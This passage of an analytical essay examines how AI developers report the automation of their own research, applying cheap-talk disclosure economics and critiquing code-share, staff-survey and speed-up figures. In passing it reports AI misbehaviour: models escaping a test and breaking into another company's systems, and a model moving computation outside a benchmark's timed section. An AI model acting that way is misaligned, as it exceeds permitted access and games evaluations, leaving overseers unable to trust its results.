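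So the "yes" disrupted one model and barely reduced total training, at least in that week and for that kind of work. OpenAI could resume as soon as its safeguards met its own standard, so the "yes" did not lead to the open-ended halt that the word "Critical" might suggest. A Critical rating for self-improvement might be much more disruptive, because the restricted model would presumably be the one doing the research, and switching to a weaker one would give up the speed-up that had triggered the rating.

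### Governments, the public and ownership

A developer also has to consider how a government might respond if the company's reports alarm it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The dispute was not about research automation, so it doesn't show that reporting a high figure for AI's share of research would provoke the same response. But it showed developers that a government can take a flagship product off the market within days. A developer that announced its AI now improves itself without people could easily cause new alarm.

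A developer gives up comparatively little by offering reassurance about human control. Kahn noticed that OpenAI was careful to stress that people remained in charge. Two days later, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in a post about the business that people "still set research priorities and judge results", immediately after describing how much work the agents did. The statement may well be accurate, but it also suits a company that wants to sell AI to employers without telling their staff that they are about to lose their jobs.

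But OpenAI's Pachocki also warned, in his essay of 6 September, that the risks would grow and that one of the main ways of monitoring models was becoming less reliable. He described the hard part of automating research as doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of" the process. This is an argument for choosing to keep people involved, which he would have little reason to make if he believed they were sure to remain indispensable.

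Intellectual property law gives companies another reason to emphasise human work. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), another held that only a human can be an inventor on a patent. The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that merely writing prompts does not normally make someone the author of what an AI produces. If a company publicly claims that AI wrote 90% of its code, anyone who copies the code can therefore argue that nobody owns most of it.

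Copyright appears to give developers only a weak incentive to report that people are still needed. Developers keep their most valuable code secret, and trade-secret law protects that code whether a person or an AI wrote it. Any worry about copyright evidently did not stop Cherny from announcing that AI wrote all of his code. The incentive might be stronger in a lawsuit or a patent application, where a company has to describe precisely what its employees contributed.

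The effect of such reports on staff is harder to document. Researchers who build systems meant to do their jobs may prefer to hear that their judgement will always matter, and managers who want to keep them have a reason to tell them so. But many of these researchers see the internal results, so a reassuring public statement would probably not mislead them for long.

### Hiring software and credit scores

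New York City created a similar incentive for employers. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override human judgement. An employer whose recruiters make the real decision does not have to do any of this, and each employer judges for itself whether its recruiters do.

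For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have honestly decided that their recruiters had the final say. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases from evasion. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for acceptable differences between groups. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

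A developer that judges its own model against its own threshold has the same kind of discretion. It usually publishes far more than those employers did, but unlike them, it can also change the rule.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company could try to get around this by claiming that a human makes the decision, when an employee just approves whatever the computer recommends. European regulators have warned in guidance that companies cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement.

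The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a subtler version in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts. It argued that it made no decisions because the banks chose whom to lend to. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

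SCHUFA was making a legal argument about who decides, and nobody had to show that it had misreported anything. So neither the case nor the New York study shows how often companies exaggerate the human role. But the court's test would be useful for AI research. OpenAI reports that its people judge which ideas and results to pursue. They contribute a great deal if they reject half of what their agents recommend, but may contribute very little if they approve nearly all of it. OpenAI has not published how often they approve those recommendations.

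### Reasons to admit a crossing

A developer that understates how much it has automated may lose trust if people find out. In July 2026, outside experts questioned why OpenAI still rated its newest model High rather than Critical for cybersecurity after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One expert told Fortune that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI "needs to say much more" about how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

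Two weeks later OpenAI made its announcement about Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It published its conclusion the day after reaching it. The criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to publish quickly, although the test results were alarming enough to explain the speed.

Anthropic has also taken precautions that it could have avoided. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, noting that its policy did not require this. It treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, though it admits that this is uncertain. These decisions are hard to explain if developers always choose the least burdensome rating.

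But they all concern hacking or weapons, and a reputation for dangerous hacking skill can help sales. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presented the Critical rating alongside a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and told customers that the same skills could help them defend themselves.

Outsiders are also more likely to catch a developer that understates a model's hacking ability than one that understates how much the model contributes to research. Other companies and government institutes can test for hacking ability, and customers or criminals will eventually discover it. If OpenAI understated how much Astra contributed to its research, most of the evidence would stay inside OpenAI. The company used outside testers for Astra's biological and cyber capabilities but lists none for self-improvement. Anthropic did have METR examine Mythos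 5's research abilities, and METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's "no".

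## Do the opposing pressures cancel out?

If a developer's reasons to overstate automation to investors offset its reasons to understate it to regulators, the developer might gain nothing by misstating it in either direction, and outsiders could mostly trust its figures.

Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s. Their models suggest that opposing pressures can produce honesty, but only if both audiences act on the same claim and the balance of rewards depends on whether the claim is true. Few of these models deal with AI and none covers claims about research automation, so applying them there is an extrapolation.

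### Claims that outsiders can check

The most optimistic model assumes that a seller can stay silent but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Only the seller knows how many are in a box, but buyers can count them afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. So even a seller with very few apples does best to give the exact number.

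Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is bad news, so the salesman reveals everything. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the sellers with the best news disclose it first, and buyers then think worse of those who stay silent, until no seller gains by withholding.

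Unravelling lets outsiders assume the worst about any figure that a company leaves out, but it works only if everyone agrees on what the worst is. All of Grossman's buyers want more apples, whereas a high figure for automation pleases investors and may alarm regulators. An AI developer that publishes nothing could be hiding a low figure from investors or a high one from regulators. Outsiders can't tell which it is hiding unless they know which audience worries the developer more.

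Milgrom's argument also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has measured its dependence on human researchers, so they can't tell whether a developer that discloses no number is withholding one or doesn't have one.

Disclosure may also be costly, because a company has to prove its claim or because competitors and regulators may use the information against it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat these costs and the possibility that a company has no information as a single obstacle, whose size only the company knows. They show that unravelling can happen even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common belief. If disastrous news is common enough, silence looks so bad that companies disclose despite the cost. But when they fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts,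 they found that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Two companies with the same news could therefore make different choices, and an outsider would learn little from a company's silence.

In practice, unravelling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that makers of healthy foods tend to adopt nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy foods often don't. It argues that AI developers can be similarly selective about which test results they publish.

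*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies a model of this kind to AI developers, although it concerns safety warnings. If a developer publishes verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability, defenders can prepare, but a rival may infer that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research. More advanced developers stay silent more often because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. In a numerical example, 18% of advanced developers with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival can't treat silence as a sign of hidden danger, because most silent developers have found nothing.

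### Claims that outsiders cannot check

All these models assume that a claim is specific enough to verify. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A patient can't check this claim because "best" could mean almost anything. Investors have just as little to check when an executive says that AI is accelerating the company's research.

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it or hold the speaker to it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things. Even then, the speaker can credibly report only a range, and the ranges become less informative as their interests diverge.

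Smith's Stanford lecture *Cheap Talk* explains the standard version of the model, which can be adapted to AI research. Suppose the share of a developer's research done by AI is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%, and the developer always wants investors to believe a figure ten points too high. Investors can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. They can trust the developer to say whether the true figure is below or above 30%. They then estimate the figure at the middle of that range, which is 15% or 65%.

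If the true figure is 25%, the developer wants investors to believe 35%. Investors would estimate 15% from a report of the lower range and 65% from a report of the higher one. Since 15% is closer to 35%, the developer honestly reports the lower range. If the true figure is 35%, it wants them to believe 45%, which is closer to 65%, so it honestly reports the higher range. The higher range is much wider, so investors learn less from that report. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, it could not credibly tell them anything.

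A developer may always want investors to believe the highest possible figure and regulators to believe the lowest. If each audience understood this and had only the developer's word to go on, both would ignore what it said.

### One public claim for both audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that two audiences may believe a speaker in public even when neither would in private. They call this "mutual discipline". One of their examples is a company that wants rating agencies to think it is doing well and its union to think it can't afford higher wages. In private, it would tell each whatever helped most. In public, a claim that helps with the agencies hurts with the union, so the company may do best to tell the truth.

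The same reasoning applies to a developer whose AI either does most of its research or doesn't. If outsiders believe that it does, the developer gains *v* from investors and loses *c* through regulation. If they believe that people do most of the research, the developer gains and loses nothing. When it speaks publicly, the developer has an incentive to tell the truth only if *v* is at least as large as *c* when the AI does most of the research, and no larger than *c* when it doesn't.

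The table shows three possible sets of stakes, with invented numbers, and what the developer would like both audiences to believe.

| Stakes | If AI does most of the research | If people do most of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Investors reward a true claim of automation more | Gains 5, loses 3: claims automation | Would gain 2, lose 3: says people do most |
| The stakes are the same either way | Gains 5, loses 3: claims automation | Gains 5, loses 3: claims automation |
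| Regulation hurts an automated developer more | Would gain 5, lose 6: says people do most | Gains 2, loses 1: claims automation |

Only the first set of stakes makes the developer honest. With the second, the developer says it has automated its research whether or not it has, so outsiders learn nothing from the claim. With the third, it wants to lie in both cases. Outsiders couldn't solve this by assuming the opposite of what the developer says, because it would then reverse its claims.

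Perfectly balanced stakes would not be much better. If the developer always gained 3 and lost 3, it would have no reason to lie but also no reason to tell the truth, and a slight change in either number would lead it to say the same thing every time. Opposing pressures therefore produce honesty only if the stakes also change with the truth, in a direction that favors honest reports.

*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) analyses a company for which the opposing pressures do cancel out. The company is about to sell shares, so it wants investors to think that demand for its product is high, but it also wants a competitor to think that demand is low and produce less. Nothing it tells either of them in private is credible, but a public statement can be because, as Smith explains, a company facing high demand cares more about keeping a large share of its own profits and less about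 deterring the competitor. Even in public, it can credibly report only a range.

The mechanism also fails if one audience matters too much. According to a summary by Raghunandan (2015), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, a company's public statement is informative only if the company is raising a moderate amount of money. If it needs very little, it cares mainly about misleading the competitor, and if it needs a great deal, it cares mainly about impressing investors. The leading AI developers have been raising tens of billions of dollars at a time, which suggests that investors may matter more to them than competitors do, at least in the months before a share sale, though nobody has measured the stakes on either side.

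It is also unclear whether the stakes for AI developers change in the right direction. A developer whose AI does most of the research may value extra money more, because it can turn computing power into progress faster. That would resemble the first row of the table. But the developer would lose more if a regulator restricted its AI, which would resemble the third row. Concern for reputation favours honesty, since a developer caught in a false claim may lose the trust of both audiences. But reputation can only restrain a developer that expects somebody to discover the truth, and Farrell and Gibbons leave it out of their model.

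The two-audience theory has some experimental support. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play games with one speaker and either one or two listeners, for small amounts of money. They compared private and public communication in ten ways. Speakers' honesty changed as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons, and listeners' trust did in eight.

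The listeners' main mistake was to focus on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignore the other listener. They improved with practice, but they knew which game they were playing. An investor listening to an AI developer has to guess what the company stands to lose from regulators, and may not think about regulators at all.

### Staying vague

A speaker who could be honest and credible in public may still prefer to say nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Both will stay while they think they have a reasonable chance, but the loser will leave if the boss announces the decision. A boss who wants to keep both therefore remains "inscrutable".

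An AI developer could be in a similar position. Investors and regulators may be equally unsure how much research AI does, but investors might buy shares in case the AI is as good as they hope, while regulators wait for stronger evidence before they intervene. With the first set of stakes in the table, a developer that is honest earns a net 2 if AI does most of the research and nothing if people do. If it stays vague, it earns 5 or 2, because it keeps the reward from investors and avoids the regulatory cost.

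So the developer would rather be vague whatever the truth is, even though both audiences would believe an honest statement. Claiming that AI is transforming its research while people remain central might suit it well, since that fits almost any division of labour.

### A different measure for each audience

A developer can also give investors and regulators different impressions while publishing precise and accurate figures. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code but speeds up its overall progress by only 20%. The company could put the 90% in a presentation to investors and the 20% in a safety report. Investors might conclude that AI does most of the research, and regulators that it doesn't, even though anyone can read both documents.

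The public can work as a check on a developer because a claim that pleases one audience hurts the developer with the other. If investors look only at the share of code and regulators only at the pace of progress, the developer no longer faces that trade-off. With the first set of stakes in the table, it gains 5 or 2 from investors and loses nothing with regulators. A critic who compares the two figures won't find a contradiction, because there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

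*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) shows that a listener in a private conversation learns exactly as much as if the speaker had no other audience. A public statement can be more informative because it commits the speaker "not to tell each receiver a different lie". But the speaker can still tell each audience different things that are all true. Although the developer in the example has published everything, each audience is in much the same position as if it had spoken to the company in private.

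Milgrom considered a related problem, in which a salesman has many pieces of data but the buyer has time for only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer with dozens of internal measures and two busy audiences could do the same with each audience, choosing different measures each time. Milgrom's buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many pieces of data there are and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. Outsiders rarely know how many measures an AI developer tracks, so they can't discount its figures as precisely.

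Accounting offers an example of what happens when both audiences use the same figure. Companies can choose between legitimate ways of calculating the cost of the goods they sell. When prices are rising, a company that counts its newest and most expensive stock as sold first will report lower profits and owe less tax. Yet many companies declined to switch to this method during the inflation of the 1970s, which puzzled economists. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that they wanted the stock market to see higher profits. The companies had to choose because they could not report low profits to the tax authority and high profits to investors.

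Farrell and Gibbons add that this is not strictly cheap talk, because a company's tax depends directly on the profits it reports. Safety frameworks are similar, because a developer's own finding about a threshold has consequences whatever outsiders believe. But the developer can usually use a different measure in its announcements to investors.

A developer that publishes two very different figures may not have chosen them to please two audiences. Research automation is complicated enough to need several measures, and a company that published only one would be easier to accuse of hiding something. Developers also sometimes put encouraging and cautious statements in the same document, as OpenAI did when it announced its research intern. This makes it harder for either audience to overlook half of the evidence, although readers still have to decide how the figures fit together.

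Separate channels don't always leave outsiders worse informed, either. Farrell and Gibbons point out that people may write more honest letters of recommendation if the subject won't read them. A developer that trusted a regulator might likewise admit in confidence what it wouldn't say in front of investors.

Ding finds a similar benefit from confidentiality in the model of safety warnings. In the numerical example, a public warning leads the rival to speed up about 61% of the time. If developers can also warn defenders confidentially, that falls to about 8%, and the share of advanced developers that report a danger rises from 18% to 31%. But in this model, a developer can't report a danger without verifiable evidence. Without such evidence of how much research its AI did, a developer could offer a regulator only its word, and confidentiality would help only if the developer already had a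 reason to be honest with that regulator.

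## How can the same work produce both large and small figures?

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave three multiples for the model's effect. Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that it sped up AI progress by a factor of less than two. These figures are compatible because they measure a single task, a person's output and a whole company's progress. A developer that wants to give investors a large figure and regulators a small one can usually find both in its own records.

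The table sets out the main measures from Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's post of 6 September 2026.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code, according to Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines in the production codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
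| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times | Lines merged per person in spring 2026, against an earlier period |
| Claude's next step against a researcher's | 64%, or about 20% | How often a Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion, at moments when the researcher had erred or had done well |
| Claude's success on open-ended tasks | 76% | Sessions that clearly succeeded without corrections, according to a Claude judge |
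| Agent-workdays at OpenAI | 3.1 per human workday | How long agents ran |
| Human help at OpenAI | Over half | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person intervened at least once |

### Shares and volumes of code

Anthropic explains in a footnote that the leaders' 90% estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the published 80% figure covers only merged lines it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls the published figure conservative because its system for tracing authorship has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other software, not people.

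Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated 10 and people typed 8. Claude's share would be 82% of all lines, but 91% of the lines written by Claude or a person. The lower figure may therefore understate how much hand-written code Claude has replaced.

Readers who take either figure as a share of the research itself will overestimate Claude's contribution. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, it would less than double engineers' productivity. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value, and staff at an AI company may use it as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test their own product.

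Anthropic's essay measures the eightfold rise in code per engineer against 2021–2025 in its introduction and against 2024 in its main text. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same answer. But it began to climb in 2025 and reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter, according to Kwa (2026), an analysis by a researcher at METR. Even if it had been that high all year, an equally weighted five-year average would be only 1.3 times the old level, and the eightfold rise would become roughly sixfold. So the introduction makes a somewhat stronger claim than the data seem to support, probably through loose wording.

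The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of a reported increase. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' working days contained changes estimated to take at least 24 hours in total. Epoch AI compares this with 2.0% a year earlier, a fourfold rise. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, when the share was 0.7%, the rise would have been almost twelvefold. The 2.0% comes from only 101 working days, so much of the difference between the two baselines could be chance.

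Anthropic also refers to the "typical engineer", although Kwa treats the eightfold figure as an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. A few people who merge very large amounts of code could raise that average a lot. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

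### Comparing Claude with a researcher

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement, which counts of code leave out, with its next-step test. In cases where the researcher had taken a detour, the models' success rate rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was about 20% in cases where the researcher had chosen well.

The way Anthropic chose the moments biases both results. A colleague of equal skill would probably have suggested something better more than half the time when a researcher's decision turned out badly, and would usually have suggested something worse when it turned out well. So 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and 20% doesn't show that it has worse.

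An overall comparison depends on how often researchers go astray, which Anthropic hasn't published. If the two kinds of moment were equally common and there were no others, the model's suggestion would win 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if detours made up over two thirds of the moments.

The judge also knew how the session had turned out after the human's choice, but could only guess what would have happened after the model's. That seems likely to hurt the researcher in the first set and help them in the second. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, and uses it mainly to track improvement between models. The test works better for that purpose because every model faced the same moments.

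The 52-fold speed-up is also more useful for comparing models than for measuring research. Claude Opus 4 reached a speed-up of about threefold on the same task in May 2025, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic excluded those attempts from the score.

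Anthropic didn't use the 52-fold figure when deciding whether the model had crossed its threshold for automated research. Recent models had passed nearly all the tests of this kind, so the company could no longer use a pass to judge whether a model was close to the threshold.

### Running time and success at OpenAI

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, not how much research they do. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on an error adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours finding something useful. One researcher can also run several agents at once, and those agents can start others. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that agents do about three quarters of the company's research, since 3.1 is about three quarters of 4.1.

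Running time can also understate how much labour agents save, because an agent may finish in an hour what would take a person a day. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the figure would fall by half. But 3.1 probably overstates the agents' role in the research, because an hour of routine monitoring counts as much as an hour spent deciding what to investigate.

OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of agents' output may understate their influence on decisions. The company measures output in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A plan takes far fewer tokens than a program, so agents could influence many decisions even if planning were a tiny part of their output.

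To estimate success rates, OpenAI took a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July 2026 and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose at each level of difficulty, but the rates include tasks in which a person had to intervene.

Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of four-to-eight-hour tasks and needed help with 55% of their successes. OpenAI could truthfully report that agents succeeded at 60% of the tasks, or that they completed 27% without help. The lower figure might understate what agents can do, because the help could range from rescuing a failing attempt to giving a short clarification that a junior colleague would also have needed.

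Anthropic's 76% success rate excludes sessions in which Claude needed corrections, so it isn't comparable with a rate that includes them. That rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months. Some of the rise in both companies' rates could come from staff learning what to delegate. The success rate goes up if researchers stop giving agents the tasks they usually fail, even if the agents haven't improved, and it can fall while the agents get better if researchers assign harder tasks. Anthropic mentions that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

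OpenAI describes its counts of code and experiments as easy to gather but hard to interpret. It also points out that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain some of the rise in experiments.

### How much faster is a researcher who produces eight times as much code?

Kwa tries to convert Anthropic's code figure into serial labour acceleration, the speed-up of every employee that would be worth as much as the AI tools. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and communicating. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and doesn't speed up anything else, then

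*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the researcher's overall speed-up and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. If coding took 30% of researchers' time, the same formula would give 1.9, and if it took 70%, it would give 4.3.

Kwa finds an overall speed-up of about three, and this figure depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding once coding becomes quick, so to produce eight times as much code they would need AI to make each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough.

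The result depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for this as well reduces the speed-up to about two.

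Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, people have redone a project's entire statistical analysis just for one sanity check. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Other estimates are lower. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on Mythos Preview, estimated 1.55 in April, with low confidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later cited a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research labour in general. Time savings can also vary widely between people in the same organisation. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that, among seven of METR's technical staff, AI had cut the time for assisted tasks by factors of about 1.5 to 13.

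### From faster researchers to faster progress

When researchers work four times as fast, AI doesn't progress four times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt converts the speedup in researchers' work into a speedup in AI progress in two steps.

Greenblatt first assumes that tripling both researchers' speed and their computing power for experiments, for example, would triple the rate at which algorithms improve. AI tools make the researchers *L* times as fast but leave the computing power unchanged. Algorithms then improve *L*^*a* times as fast, where *a* is the weight of labour in research. His best guess for *a* is 0.55, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

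He then attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't accelerate in this model. That gives

progress multiplier = (2/3) × *L*^*a* + 1/3

The table applies the formula to three estimates of *L*. The last row shows the *L* that would double the pace of progress, which is Anthropic's example of dramatic acceleration.

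| Serial labour acceleration (*L*) | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.55 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey, at face value) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| *L* needed to double progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the choice of *a* if *L* is 4, but that choice hardly matters if *L* is 1.55, because progress then falls well short of doubling.

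The right value of *a* is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In a July 2026 note on a newer economic model, METR researchers still called the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the model's most uncertain relationship. They added that AI companies could release much more data that would help.

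The result also depends on how "progress" is defined. The Mythos Preview card describes Anthropic's threshold both as doubling the pace of AI progress and as roughly compressing two years of "AI R&D progress" into one. Greenblatt treats AI R&D as only the part of progress that comes from better algorithms. Counting only that part, as Kwa does, an *L* of 4 gives a multiplier of 2.1 at Greenblatt's preferred *a*, and an *L* of 3.5 is enough to cross the threshold. The survey result would therefore fall below the threshold under the first wording and above it under the second, though Anthropic presumably meant both to describe the same thing.

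Progress can also be very fast when the multiplier is below two, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. In one of Kwa's examples, computing power grows eightfold in two years while researchers become about 3.5 times as fast. Research then goes about five times as fast, but AI accounts for only a doubling.

### Anthropic's implied assumption

Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so the required gain would be about fortyfold. The card mentions an estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output but doesn't give the number.

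We can infer *a*, which Anthropic never stated, from Greenblatt's formula. An *L* of 40 doubles progress if *a* is about 0.25, because 40^0.25 is about 2.5, and two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. This *a* is lower than any that Greenblatt calls plausible. But Anthropic said "roughly", and if it meant that *L* would have to reach 20, the implied *a* would be about 0.3.

The inference also assumes that Anthropic uses a model like Greenblatt's. Anthropic points out that research tends to yield less as effort increases, an effect Greenblatt deliberately sets aside. He is also less sure that his formula applies to speed-ups above about 30 times. Even so, he is very sceptical that progress would only double if every employee worked 40 times as fast.

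The staff's fourfold estimate may instead reflect how much faster they finish tasks, rather than *L*. Speed can increase more than the value of the work, as it did in a survey by METR (2026). If a survey answer of 4 corresponds to an *L* of 1.55, an answer of 40 might correspond to an *L* of about 5, and Anthropic and Greenblatt would hardly disagree. Greenblatt considers this reading acceptable but thinks Anthropic should say so if that is what it means.

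A low *a* is convenient for a company that would rather not cross its own threshold, but that doesn't show that Anthropic chose it for this reason. Computing power may be the main limit on its research. The company's experience with Mythos Preview offers some support for a low conversion rate. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on positive claims, so it was more likely to find exaggerated contributions than overlooked ones.

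### From code to finished software

The best evidence of how gains shrink on the way to a finished product comes from outside the AI companies. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to reduce the number of people in the comparison group who were already using AI privately.

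Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are bundles of changes that developers record as they work. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. A company could describe the same developers as 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on what it chose to count.

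Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human effort that each stage requires, such as reviewing the code, combining it with other people's work and deciding when it is ready. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this effort. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code would produce only a limited gain in finished software unless AI also took over the later stages. A tool that helps with reviews could therefore increase output more than one that writes code much faster.

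They found that agents working alongside a developer raised the number of lines of code to about 8.4 times its previous level, close to Anthropic's eightfold rise, yet releases increased by only 20%. Anthropic's engineers may have gained more than that, since they are unusually skilled with these tools and can redesign their work around them. Counting releases can also understate the benefit, because a release with a dozen new features counts the same as one with a single correction.

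The researchers also looked for benefits that a count of releases would miss. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which would include most of an AI developer's research code.

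These results still cast some doubt on Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Kwa rejects the idea that code is a very poor substitute for other research work because it implies that Anthropic's researchers have almost stopped coding, which he finds implausible. But he assumes they divide their time in the way that most benefits research. If they instead write a lot of extra code because it has become easy and enjoyable, they could produce eight times as much code and gain far less than his model predicts. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the share of time its researchers spend coding now and the share they spent before they had AI.

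## How far can staff surveys be trusted?

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview came from its own employees, as did much of its evidence that earlier models could not replace a junior researcher. Employees know the work better than outsiders do, and a company can survey them cheaply. But they have to compare a month with AI to an imaginary month without it, and people can get this badly wrong even when they have no reason to distort their answers.

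### Sincere mistakes about speed

The best-known evidence of such mistakes comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed real tasks from a large open-source project, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours on average.

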